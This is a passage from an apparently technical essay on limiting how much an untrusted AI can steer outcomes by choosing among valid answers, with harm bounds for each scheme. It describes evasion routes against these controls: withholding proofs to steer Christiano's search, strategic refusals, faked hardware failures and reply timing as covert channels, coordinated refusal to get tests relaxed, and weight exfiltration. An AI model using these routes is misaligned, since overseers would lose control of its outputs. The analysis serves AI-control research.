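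This guarantee requires most of the models to be safe. If people count on only one being safe, a hostile model can make the procedure return nothing every time, although the limit on harmful answers still holds.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better on both risk and missing answers, if we judge risk by the worst possible choice of which s models are safe. The only way to get more answers without accepting more risk is therefore to make the safe models agree more. For short answers, such as yes or no, they may agree often. For long answers, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, because there are so many ways to word the same thing. Long proofs and computer programs leave an answerer the most choice, and consensus sampling is most likely to return nothing for them.

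One suggestion is to train models to imitate a shared baseline, such as a small trusted model restricted to answers that pass a validity test. For a theorem, this baseline would give only valid proofs, each in proportion to how likely the small model is to write it. The small model would rarely find a valid proof on its own, so more capable models would have to find proofs in its style. Kalai and colleagues leave this largely to future work.

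Kalai and colleagues also tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources were ordinary, and every image from a third concealed a 67-bit number. Picking a source at random would return one of the third source's images a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in trials with 30 prompts. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and 0% with R = 4. The experiment, which they describe as a sanity check, was an easy case. The two ordinary sources used the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

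*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that answers are often missing and proposes a variant that always returns an answer. The variant keeps the rejected answers and, if all R rounds fail, returns one of them. This adds a term to the limit on risk, equal to the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible, but it is large when the models rarely agree. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 100 rounds all fail about 90% of the time. The untrusted models may also have written some of the rejected answers, so the proof that they have only R + 1 options no longer works. A missing answer is usually safer when the goal is to limit an answerer's influence.

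### Replaying a language model's choices

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it then picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called the *seed*. A trusted checker with the seed can repeat the calculation and find the token the software should have picked. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes make more than one token plausible, so the checker has to accept a few alternatives. A token can carry at most as many bits of information as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the checker would accept at that position.

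Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured this limit on several openly available models in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5% of the information a token could otherwise carry. If a model has about 130,000 tokens to choose from, each could carry up to 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is less than a tenth of a bit. Sending a given amount of data would therefore take more than 200 times as long. A real attacker would probably send even less per token, because the limit assumes they can use every token the checker would accept. But the figure comes from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts for which the checker would accept more tokens.

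The seed has to be outside the attacker's control, since choosing among seeds would be another way of choosing among answers. The method also assumes that people trust the model and worry about someone tampering with the computer that runs it. Rinberg and colleagues note that the method offers no protection if leaking information is the model's intended behaviour. When the model is the untrusted answerer, a successful replay shows only that the answer came from that model.

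## Adding up refusals, timing and repeated questions

An acceptance test limits one answer at a time, but most people would consult an AI more than once. To measure the AI's total choice in bits, we count the different *records* it could produce over a whole session and take the base-2 logarithm. A record is everything that gets out: every answer, every refusal and, if anyone can observe it, the time of each reply.

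When the questions are independent, the counts multiply, so the bits add. If the clinic asks for a new schedule every week for a year and eight schedules pass each time, the answerer can choose among 8⁵² possible records, which is 156 bits.

Often, however, people decide what to ask next after seeing an answer. The possible sessions then form a tree that branches at each question, with one leaf for each complete session. The answerer's choice is the logarithm of the number of leaves. Suppose the clinic asks a follow-up question with 16 valid answers, but only if Ben works on Thursday. He does so in four of the eight schedules, so the tree has 4 × 16 + 4 = 68 leaves, or 6.1 bits. Averaging would give too low a figure, because the follow-up comes after half of the schedules, and adding half of its four bits to the original three gives only five.

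*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of count for statisticians who test one idea after another on the same data. If k bits are enough to describe all the results so far, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of results before the next test, however the statistician chooses it.

People seldom know the whole tree in advance, but they can get an upper bound by multiplying together the largest possible number of valid answers at each step. For the clinic, that gives 8 × 16 = 128, or seven bits. The bound covers the answerer's influence over which questions people ask, because that influence works through its earlier answers.

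A session has to include every question whose answer could affect the same decision or reach the same reader. Clearing the AI's memory doesn't start a new session, because people remember the earlier answers and may have acted on them. Switching to another AI doesn't start one either if the two AIs might cooperate.

Small amounts of choice add up. Holland and colleagues found that in a debate the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies Rinberg and colleagues' replay limit of about 0.1 bits per token to a large data centre. With 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the centre runs at full capacity and the attacker controls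 all of its output.

### Refusing to answer

If a question has N valid answers, an AI that can also refuse has N + 1 options. For the clinic, this makes nine options, or 3.17 bits instead of 3. The effect is largest for questions with only one valid answer. A 600-digit number has only one set of prime factors, but an AI that can give them or say nothing has two options, or one bit.

A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". At one bit per question, a kilobyte takes about 8,000 questions. The post's author thought the total could be much worse than that if the AI tricked people into asking many questions or relaxing the test.

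Something similar already happens on Ethereum, a digital ledger whose participants deposit money and take turns adding blocks of transactions. Turns come in groups of 32, and a shared random number determines who gets each turn in the next group. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, explain how participants can manipulate this number. Everyone who adds a block also contributes to the random number, and each turn has only one valid contribution, but a participant can skip a turn. Someone with the last three turns in a group can calculate the results of all 2³ = 8 patterns of contributing and skipping, and choose the most profitable. That participant has three bits of choice, even though each turn has only one valid contribution.

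If an AI can break off partway through an answer, refusal gives it more than one extra option. Cankaya and colleagues consider an AI that writes up to 8,000 tokens and can fake a hardware failure at any point, so that its choice of where to stop can carry up to 13 bits. They expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a data centre with 200,000 processors, and fake failures at that rate could carry about 1,000 bits a day. When people don't need to read an answer as the AI writes it, a trusted program can hold the answer until it is complete and discard it if it is unfinished, so that stopping early has the same effect as saying nothing.

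### Choosing when to answer

If the clinic's answerer can reply at any second within ten minutes, and someone can see when the reply arrives, the answerer has 600 × 8 = 4,800 ways to answer and one way to refuse. That is 12.2 bits, most of which come from the timing rather than the schedule. An observer who can measure milliseconds could receive 22.2 bits.

A fixed reporting time, like the ten minutes in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, brings the number of options back to nine. Any later answer counts as a refusal. But every question then takes as long as the slowest one.

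A flexible schedule can save some of this time. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed delaying a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. A program predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time. If an output isn't ready by then, the program switches to a slower schedule.

Suppose the program releases each reply after one minute and doubles the wait whenever a reply isn't ready, up to 64 minutes, so it can double the wait at most six times. Over 1,000 questions, each doubling can happen at any question or not at all, so there are at most 1,001⁶ timing patterns, or about 60 bits. If the answerer could instead pick any second within a minute for each reply, it would have about 5,900 bits of choice.

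The same researchers tested a version for web services in Zhang, Askarov and Myers, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. When they sorted requests into seven types and made a separate prediction for each, timing could reveal at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests, and their test page took about 30% longer to load. With only two types, the limit was lower, but the page took almost three times as long to load.

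### Searching for a proof one question at a time

Christiano's plan for getting a complete proof from untrusted genies used only yes-or-no questions. Each question went to a new genie through the one-bit filter, which reports "yes" only if the genie submits a valid proof of the kind requested.

The owner first asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on up to some limit L, and stops at the first success. This may look like L bits of choice, because there can be L yes-or-no questions. But the search can succeed at only one length or fail at all of them, so there are at most L + 1 records, or

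log₂(L + 1) bits

For L = 10 million, that is about 23 bits instead of 10 million. The limit holds even if the genies are dishonest.

The owner now knows that a proof of a certain length exists, and asks further questions to find its symbols one at a time, assuming that each is a 0 or a 1. The owner first asks whether there is a proof of this length that begins with 0 and, if not, whether there is one that begins with 1. If the answer is "yes" for 1, the owner asks about 10 and then, if necessary, 11. Honest genies that can find every proof would have no choice about the result, which would be the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first if there are several of that length.

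Genies that withhold proofs can lead the owner somewhere else. Suppose there are exactly four valid proofs, 01, 100, 110 and 111, and the genies want the owner to end up with 110:

| Request | Valid proofs | What the genie does | Filter's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | None | Has nothing to submit | No |
| Length 2 | 01 | Withholds it | No |
| Length 3 | 100, 110, 111 | Submits 110 | Yes |
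| Length 3, begins with 0 | None | Has nothing to submit | No |
| Length 3, begins with 1 | 100, 110, 111 | Submits 110 | Yes |
| Length 3, begins with 10 | 100 | Withholds it | No |
| Length 3, begins with 11 | 110, 111 | Submits 110 | Yes |
| The proof 110 | 110 | Submits 110 | Yes |

These genies lead the owner to 110 by withholding two proofs, whereas honest genies would have led the owner to 01. The filter doesn't block this because the same valid proof backs every "yes".

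The genies can use this method to deliver any valid proof. They withhold everything until the search reaches the length of the proof they want, and then submit that proof whenever it fits the request. If there are N valid proofs up to the maximum length, the genies can choose any of them, so they regain all log₂ N bits of choice. They can also make the search fail, for example by backing a "yes" for proofs that begin with 1 and then withholding every proof that begins with 10 or 11. If a program runs the search and reports only a finished proof or a failure, it has N + 1 possible reports.

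A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the genies could do this without communicating. Each could pick the same obvious target, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message, and withhold any proof that would lead the search away from it.

#### A shortcut with the same flaw

Finding a 10-million-symbol proof one symbol at a time could take 30 million questions, 10 million to find its length and up to two for each symbol. Christiano also described a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof with a trillion symbols. It uses about 40 questions to find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. It uses about 40 more to find how many random constraints, like those in approximate counting, it takes to leave only one or two proofs. A genie then sends a complete proof that meets all the constraints.

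Withholding is even easier here. If the genies refuse every request that includes a random constraint, the search ends with no constraints. The owner concludes that only one or two proofs exist and lets the last genie send one, which can be any valid proof of the chosen length. About 40 refusals are enough to remove all the random constraints, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid proofs.

### Punishing failure

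Christiano hoped to prevent this by destroying every genie that failed to produce a proof, including those that failed honestly. For example, a genie asked for a one-symbol proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be destroyed whatever it does. Christiano was not worried about such genies, because a genie that can't find a proof can't influence the result.

A bigger problem is that a genie might accept the punishment. One commenter imagined genies that want paperclips, staples and buckets. They could cooperate to get the owner to accept a proof that leads to the release of a new AI, which would then make some of each. Each genie might gain enough from this to outweigh its own destruction. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme and said that, for it to work, the genies would have to value the owner's generosity now more than control of the world later. One suggestion was to use an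 AI that cares only about whether someone presses a reward button or a punishment button first.

But nobody knew how to prove that such an AI would behave as expected. Christiano noted that it might hold back because it suspected it was in a simulation and that the real button would respond to something else. He later gave up on the scheme and wrote in a comment that the problem was "not pinned down enough to be challenging rather than incoherent".

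Penalties are more promising when an opponent's potential gain is known. Alpturer and colleagues calculated this gain for Ethereum. If every turn pays the same, a participant with 35% of the deposits can increase its income by about 6% by skipping turns strategically. If a run of five or more turns also brings a large bonus, the gain is at least 13%. They also looked for the smallest penalty that would make skipping turns almost worthless for participants with 5% to 10% of the deposits. The penalty had to be larger for participants with larger deposits and for types of reward that made manipulation more profitable.

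Small operators on Ethereum also miss 1–2% of their turns by accident. The proposed penalty is therefore heaviest for missing several turns near the end of a group, where skipping can change the random number, and light or zero for most isolated mistakes. People could also punish an AI more for a suspicious series of refusals than for a single one. But they would have to guess how large the penalty should be, because they don't know what an untrusted AI wants or how much it would gain by refusing.

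### Requiring a proof of every "no"

The genies can steer Christiano's search because they have to prove a "yes" but can answer "no" without proof. Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, proposes that the AI should have to prove both answers. To answer "no" when asked for a proof that begins with 10, for example, it would have to prove that none exists. In the example with four proofs, the AI could no longer skip 01, because it can't prove that there is no proof of length 2. The search can then end only with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, or with no result.

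An ordinary proof that something doesn't exist can be far too long to check. In extreme cases, proofs that a formula has no solution have taken up hundreds of terabytes (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024, *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*). Fischer would instead use *interactive proofs* such as the sum-check protocol, which applies here because "no such proof exists" means the count of such proofs is zero.

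Czerner and colleagues built an interactive system of this kind for proving that a formula has no solution. The chance of accepting a false claim about a formula of length n is at most 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the AI does. In their experiments, the checker was several orders of magnitude faster than it would have been with an ordinary proof, while the program producing the proof slowed down by a nearly constant factor. But their method relies on a procedure from the 1960s, and modern SAT solvers are several orders of magnitude faster. They say it has no practical use in SAT solving yet.

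Small chances of error also add up over a long search. If each check had a one in 10¹⁰ chance of accepting a false claim, the chance of accepting at least one false claim in 30 million checks would be at most 0.3%.

The larger difficulty is that an AI may find a proof but be unable to show that it is the shortest. Interactive proofs only make such a claim easier to check. An honest AI would then have to give up, and people couldn't tell whether it had given up or refused.

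#### The choice that remains

If the AI must prove every reply, its only choice at each step is whether to answer or refuse. If people end the search at the first refusal, Q questions can produce only Q + 1 different records. For 30 million questions, that is about 25 bits of choice, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid proofs. If a trusted program runs the search and reports only the finished proof or a failure, the AI has one bit of choice.

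One bit per search can still matter if people respond to a failure by trying something else. Suppose they plan to request designs for 16 machines, one at a time, and build the first one they get a design for. Each request has only one valid answer. By refusing until its favourite comes up, the AI can choose any of the 16 machines, and by refusing every request it can choose none. That gives it 17 options, or 4.1 bits. Fischer describes such strategic refusal as a potentially fatal obstacle to the whole approach.

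### Fixing the questions in advance

Fischer suggests that people could commit before the session to what they will ask after each possible reply. The AI could then no longer lead them to a question they had never intended to ask, and they could count the possible conversations in advance.

A plan doesn't guarantee that the count will be small. A fixed list of 1,000 questions with one valid answer each still allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of answers and refusals, or 1,000 bits. People can lower this by limiting the number of refusals. If they end the session at the third one, the number of possible records is the number of ways to place at most three refusals among 1,000 questions:

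1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 ≈ 167 million

which is 27.3 bits. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count for a program that answers yes-or-no questions about a set of test data and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. The search for the length of a proof is the simplest case, because it stops after one "yes" and therefore has at most L + 1 records.

A strict limit on refusals also ends the session after three honest failures. People who don't know enough to plan every question may get little useful work done. Fischer warns that the restriction could severely handicap an ambitious project, because people would need to work out almost the whole strategy themselves.

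### Comparing several answerers

People could also put the same question to several AIs. If a question has one valid answer, a refusal changes the result only if all the AIs refuse, so one capable and cooperative AI would remove that bit of choice. In the example with four proofs, such an AI would have submitted 01, showing that a proof of length 2 exists, and the others could not have steered the search to 110.

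Comparing AIs can also expose one that withholds answers. If a weaker AI solves a problem and a stronger one says it can't, people have a reason to stop using the stronger one or retrain it. Fischer suggests giving different AIs problems of different estimated difficulty and looking for failures that don't match those estimates. This is not completely reliable, because nobody can predict exactly how hard a new problem will be for a particular AI.

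The method fails if every AI that can solve the problem withholds the answer. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes how this might happen without any communication. All AIs above a certain level of ability might recognise the same type of question as one to refuse, in the hope that people will relax the test. A commenter added that newly trained AIs might even cooperate with AIs already scrapped, as part of one long plan to escape and reward them all. The post's author replied that this would take almost perfect coordination, because each AI would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people could find the answer with the other AIs' help, and one wrong guess could expose it.

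## Turning bits into a bound on harm

A short inequality gives an upper bound on the harm an untrusted AI could do, based on how many bits of choice it has among valid answers. To use it, we also have to estimate how harmful a random valid answer would be, which is often harder than counting the valid answers.

### Why N answers multiply harm by at most N

Give each acceptable answer *a* a harm, h(a), which is never negative. It might be a cost in dollars or the probability of a disaster. If someone picked an answer uniformly at random, the expected harm would be the average over S:

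average harm = (1/N) × Σ h(a)

An answerer with its own purposes gives each answer some probability p(a). No probability is greater than 1, so

expected harm = Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ Σ h(a) = N × average harm = 2ᵏ × average harm

If h(a) is the probability that answer *a* leads to some event, the same line shows that no way of choosing can make the event more than N times as likely as a random choice would.

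In *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, Dodis and Yu (2012) prove a more general version of this bound for cryptography, where a secret key may be less random than it should be. If no answer is more than 2ᵈ times as likely as it would be under a uniform choice, the expected harm is at most 2ᵈ times the average harm under a uniform choice. An AI that can choose freely among N = 2ᵏ answers has d = k, so its bound is N times the average. If trusted software keeps every answer's probability within R times its uniform probability, the bound is R times the average instead.

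The harm reaches the bound when only one answer is harmful and the answerer picks it. Suppose one of the clinic's eight schedules would cost $8,000 in overtime and the other seven would cost nothing. A random schedule costs $1,000 on average, but the answerer can choose the $8,000 one, which costs eight times as much. If every schedule costs $1,000, the answerer's choice makes no difference, although the bound is still $8,000.

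The bound holds only if no harm is negative, because savings could otherwise cancel losses. If four schedules save $1,000 and four lose $1,000, the average is zero, but the answerer can still cause a loss of $1,000. Counting each saving as zero harm gives an average of $500 and a bound of 8 × $500, or $4,000. Dodis and Yu also prove a version that allows negative values and uses the average of their squares. In this example, it gives a bound of √(8 × 1,000²), or about $2,800.

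### Ten bits and twenty bits

Suppose a random acceptable answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster. With 10 bits of choice, an untrusted AI can raise that chance to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With 20 bits, the bound is 1,048,576 in a million, which is over 100% and therefore no guarantee at all.

The missing guarantee reflects a real danger. If only one of 2²⁰ acceptable answers is certain to cause a disaster, a random choice has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, but an answerer that can find the fatal answer can cause the disaster every time. With only 1,024 answers, a single fatal one would make a random choice cause a disaster one time in 1,024, so a baseline of one in a million rules out any answer that is certain to cause a disaster. The worst case is then one answer with about a 0.1% chance of disaster and 1,023 harmless ones.

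To keep the risk below a chosen level, people need

k ≤ log₂(acceptable risk / baseline risk)

If they accept a risk of one in a million and the baseline is one in a billion, they can allow about 10 bits. The clinic's year of weekly schedules gives the answerer 156 bits. The bound is then useful only if a random year of schedules has less than about a 10⁻⁴⁷ chance of disaster, which nobody could establish by experience.

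### When the spread of harm is known

The bound allows for the case where a single answer causes all the harm. If harm is spread more evenly across the answers, having more answers to choose from adds less to the harm an AI can do.

Suppose the harms of the N answers are random draws from a distribution with mean μ. The distribution is *light-tailed* with scale σ if extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer. The exact condition is that the average of e^(λ(h−μ)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. The expected harm of the worst answer is then at most

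μ + σ√(2 ln N)

To prove this, let M be the amount by which the worst harm exceeds μ, and take any positive λ. Then e^(λM) is one of the N terms e^(λ(h−μ)), so it can't exceed their sum, which averages at most N·e^(λ²σ²/2). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2

Setting λ = √(2 ln N)/σ turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 ln N). This is about 3.7σ at 10 bits, 5.3σ at 20 bits and 37σ at 1,000 bits.

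*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) applies the same formula to researchers who search their data for striking results. In one example, a researcher looks at 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss. By this formula, chance alone could inflate the reported figure by up to 3.9σ on average. The paper's general bound replaces ln N with the mutual information between the choice and the random errors. Applied to harm, this means an answerer that can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones does no more damage on average than a random choice. If it can identify the worst 1,024 of 2²⁰ answers but picks among them at random, the limit falls from 5.3σ to 3.7σ.

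#### Heavy tails

Some kinds of harm have no such regular spread. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common, and the chance of a harm greater than x may fall only as a power of x, such as C·x^(−α). Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, show that for α > 1 the expected maximum of N such draws is approximately

(CN)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α)

where Γ, the gamma function, supplies a constant that depends only on α. If C = 1, α = 2 and the smallest harm is 1, the mean is only 2. The worst of 2¹⁰ answers has an expected harm of about 57, and the worst of 2²⁰ about 1,800. As α approaches 1, the growth becomes almost proportional to N, as in the bound for a single catastrophic answer.

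*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers intermediate cases, where tails fall roughly as e^(−x^θ) and the maximum grows as (log N)^(1/θ). The table shows how the worst harm, measured from the mean, grows in each case, ignoring constants.

| Chance of harm above x | Growth with k | Increase from 10 to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Like a normal distribution (θ = 2) | √k | 1.4 times |
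| e^(−x) (θ = 1) | k | 2 times |
| e^(−√x) (θ = ½) | k² | 4 times |
| x^(−2) | 2^(k/2) | 32 times |

If harm has a ceiling, such as the value of the factory that will use the answer, the worst harm levels off as it approaches that ceiling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) summarizes the general theory. After suitable rescaling, the maximum of many draws follows one of three distributions: Gumbel for light tails, Fréchet for heavy tails and Weibull for bounded values.

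Average harm can be a poor guide to which question is safer. Carpentier and Valko note that heavy-tailed sources often have a low mean. If a question's answers have a mean harm of 10 and a light tail with σ = 1, the expected worst harm at 20 bits is at most 15.3. The heavy-tailed question above has a mean harm of only 2, but its expected worst harm at 20 bits is about 1,800.

Heavy tails also make it unsafe to limit only an answerer's average departure from a baseline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a distribution is heavy-tailed, a tiny average departure can raise the distribution's mean by any amount. Suppose answers that each do a billion dollars of damage come up once in 10¹² tries under the baseline. An answerer that gives them once in a million tries adds $1,000 to the expected harm of every answer, but by the usual measure it departs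 from the baseline by only about 0.00002 bits.

#### Telling light tails from heavy ones

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers during training, produce scores with heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, then plotted the scores against those expected from a normal or an exponential distribution. They also used the *Hill estimator*, which measures how quickly the largest values thin out. For a power law, it settles near 1/α as the cutoff for "largest" changes.

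Most of the scores looked roughly normal, but one model's scores for random text included an outlier that left its result ambiguous. A sample of 30,000 will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 30,000, so it can't show what an answerer with 20 bits might find. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used a program to search for unusually high-scoring text, and it found only small rewards.

The same tests would work for harm if people could measure it across many answers. Past damage can also help show whether harm has a heavy tail, because when a sum of heavy-tailed losses is very large, one extreme loss usually accounts for most of it. If a few incidents caused most of the damage from past software flaws, it would be unwise to assume that harm from AI-written software has a light tail.

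#### Nobody draws the acceptable set at random

The formulas for the worst of N draws treat the harms as random, but the question and the acceptance test determine S. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a version that works for a fixed set. It starts from a reference distribution, which here is a uniform choice from S. If harm is light-tailed with scale σ under that distribution, any other way of choosing raises the expected harm by at most

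σ√(2 × KL)

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new way of choosing departs from the reference. For a choice among N answers it is at most ln N, which gives σ√(2 ln N) again. A cleverer answerer can't beat this limit.

But σ now has to describe the actual set, including its worst answer. Suppose one of 2²⁰ answers does $1 billion of damage and the rest do none. The standard deviation is about $1 million, and 5.3 times that is only about $5 million. The formula still holds, because σ must meet the condition for a light tail and the standard deviation does not. The smallest σ that does is at least $190 million. Anyone who estimated σ from a few thousand sampled answers would almost certainly see no damage and conclude that σ is zero.

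### Fischer's random constraint

People can get around this problem by making part of the acceptance test random, as Fischer proposes in *How to safely use an optimizer*. After settling the question and the rest of the test, they draw a random condition that keeps about one answer in m. Let D be the number of dangerous answers in S. If m is far greater than D and far less than N, the condition will probably remove every dangerous answer and still leave many safe ones.

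Fischer uses a random hash function to sort all possible answers into m boxes, and accepts only the answers in one chosen box. Each answer must be equally likely to land in any box, and any two answers must land independently. The parity constraints that approximate counters use have these properties, and 40 of them keep one answer in 2⁴⁰. For answers of 60,000 bits, drawing 40 constraints takes about 2.4 million coin flips, whereas deciding separately whether to keep each of the 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible answers would be impossible.

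#### Two ways to fail

A dangerous answer might survive. Each one has a 1/m chance, and there are D of them, so

Pr[a dangerous answer survives] ≤ D/m

It is also possible that nothing survives. Let X be the number of acceptable answers that meet the condition. On average, X is N/m. Because any two answers survive independently, the variance of X is the sum of N separate variances of (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is less than N/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity falls at least a distance t from its average is at most its variance divided by t². When X = 0, that distance is N/m, so

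Pr[nothing survives] ≤ (N/m) / (N/m)² = m/N

Suppose N = 2⁶⁰ and D = 2²⁰. The choice of m then has these effects:

| m | Chance that a dangerous answer survives, at most | Chance that nothing survives, at most | Bits of choice left, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 30 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 20 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

With m = 2⁴⁰, the answerer still has about a million answers to choose from, but probably none of them is dangerous. The central inequality leads to the same conclusion. A random acceptable answer is dangerous with probability D/N = 2⁻⁴⁰, and an answerer with 20 bits of choice can multiply that by at most 2²⁰, to 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Without the random condition, the answerer would have 60 bits of choice, and the inequality would not limit the probability of a dangerous answer at all.

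The proof requires the set of dangerous answers to be fixed before the random draw. An accomplice who knows the condition could number the surviving answers and treat each number as a message. Whether an answer is dangerous would then depend on the condition, and the D/m bound wouldn't apply. The message could still be no longer than the 20 bits of choice that remain.

#### Spare versions, silence and cost

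People must count different versions of the same dangerous answer separately, unless a trusted program merges them first. Suppose every answer allows 40 yes-or-no changes of wording that don't affect what it does. D then rises from 2²⁰ to 2⁶⁰, and N from 2⁶⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. If people overlook this and keep m at 2⁴⁰, about a million dangerous versions will survive, and the answerer only has to find one. Raising m to 2⁸⁰ restores both one-in-a-million bounds.

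If no answer comes back at m = 2⁴⁰, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that none existed. Otherwise, the AI couldn't find one or is withholding it. One commenter suggested starting with a huge m and lowering it until a proof appears, which would leave the AI only a couple of bits of choice. An AI could exploit this by withholding answers, but people could reduce the danger by setting a minimum m in advance and dropping parity constraints one at a time. Each new set of surviving answers then contains the earlier ones, so the risk over the whole process is at most D divided by the minimum. With a minimum of 2³⁵, that is about 1 in 33,000.

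The condition can also make the AI's job much harder. An AI that could only generate acceptable answers and test them would need about a trillion attempts at m = 2⁴⁰. Another commenter worried that people might have to train a more capable, and so more dangerous, AI to meet the condition. Fischer suggests that a smaller m might be enough for an AI of limited ability, because a dangerous answer does no damage if it is too hard for the AI to find. This assumes that, as m increases, safe answers don't become harder to find at a faster rate than dangerous ones, which Fischer had not examined in detail.

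### Are dangerous answers rare?

The two failure bounds multiply to D/N, whatever m is:

(D/m) × (m/N) = D/N

The weakest part of the proposal is that both bounds can be small only if dangerous answers are very rare among the acceptable ones. If one acceptable answer in 100 is dangerous, no choice of m can bring both bounds below 10%. To get both down to one in a million, at most about one acceptable answer in a trillion can be dangerous.

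Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if someone has highly optimized it for a harmful goal, and that highly optimized answers are rare. The argument is convincing for hidden messages. A message of 100 characters takes 800 bits in ordinary computer text. Even if 2²⁰⁰ messages of that length made sense, random choices of wording would have only a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of spelling one of them in a code fixed beforehand. Fischer similarly argues that software backdoors that depend on an obscure compiler bug should be very rare among the valid ways to write a program.

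The argument is much less convincing for ordinary carelessness. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that there are far more ways to make a computer system insecure than secure. An AI trying to escape may not need an elaborate plan if most acceptable plans leave some security gap, as in the dispute over which database to use. Such a gap can appear without anyone optimizing the answer to include it. If half of all acceptable answers have one, a random choice is dangerous half the time, and no random condition will help.

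Fischer agreed that the method suits only goals for which most acceptable answers have no dangerous side effects. A request for 10³⁰ paperclips would fail this test. But Fischer thought ordinary security gaps would be easier to deal with, because people would be defending themselves against other people and accidents instead of a superintelligent opponent. Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for any project ambitious enough to change the course of history, since most such projects involve technology that could easily take over the world. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

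#### Estimating D

If people had a practical, reliable test for danger, they could add it to the acceptance test, and D would be zero. They therefore need to estimate D only for dangers that no such test would catch. Experts can still learn something about D by examining random answers from a trusted source, because nobody has chosen those answers to fool them.

However, sampling can't show that dangerous answers are extremely rare. If experts examine 1,000 random acceptable answers and find none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% are. At best, the two failure bounds could then both be about 5.5%. To show in the same way that the dangerous fraction is below 2⁻⁴⁰, experts would have to examine more than three trillion answers.

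Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a faster method called *importance sampling* in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a language model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/100. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

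That is still far from one in a trillion, and the method relies on an automated judge to recognize harm. It also measures how often a particular model gives harmful answers, which may differ greatly from their share of S. But the results show how misleading a small sample can be. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may not hold for a similar one.

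People can also extrapolate from observed cases, but the result depends on the tail they assume for the distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test requests to predict the risk from the worst of up to 90,000 requests. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.67 for a method based on a Gumbel tail and 2.37 for one that assumed a log-normal distribution.

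The AI itself is of little help in finding an upper limit on D. Fischer suggests asking it for dangerous answers that meet a random condition, discarding them, and seeing how large m can get before the AI fails. As with N, this can show that D is large but not that it is small, because the AI can fail on purpose. The best evidence for an upper limit may come from an argument about the particular danger, such as one about how many separate details must be exactly right for a backdoor to work.

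### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's idea of a *quantilizer*, an AI designed to pursue a goal without choosing the most extreme way to achieve it. The designers start with a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and rank them by how well they serve the goal. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the top 10%.

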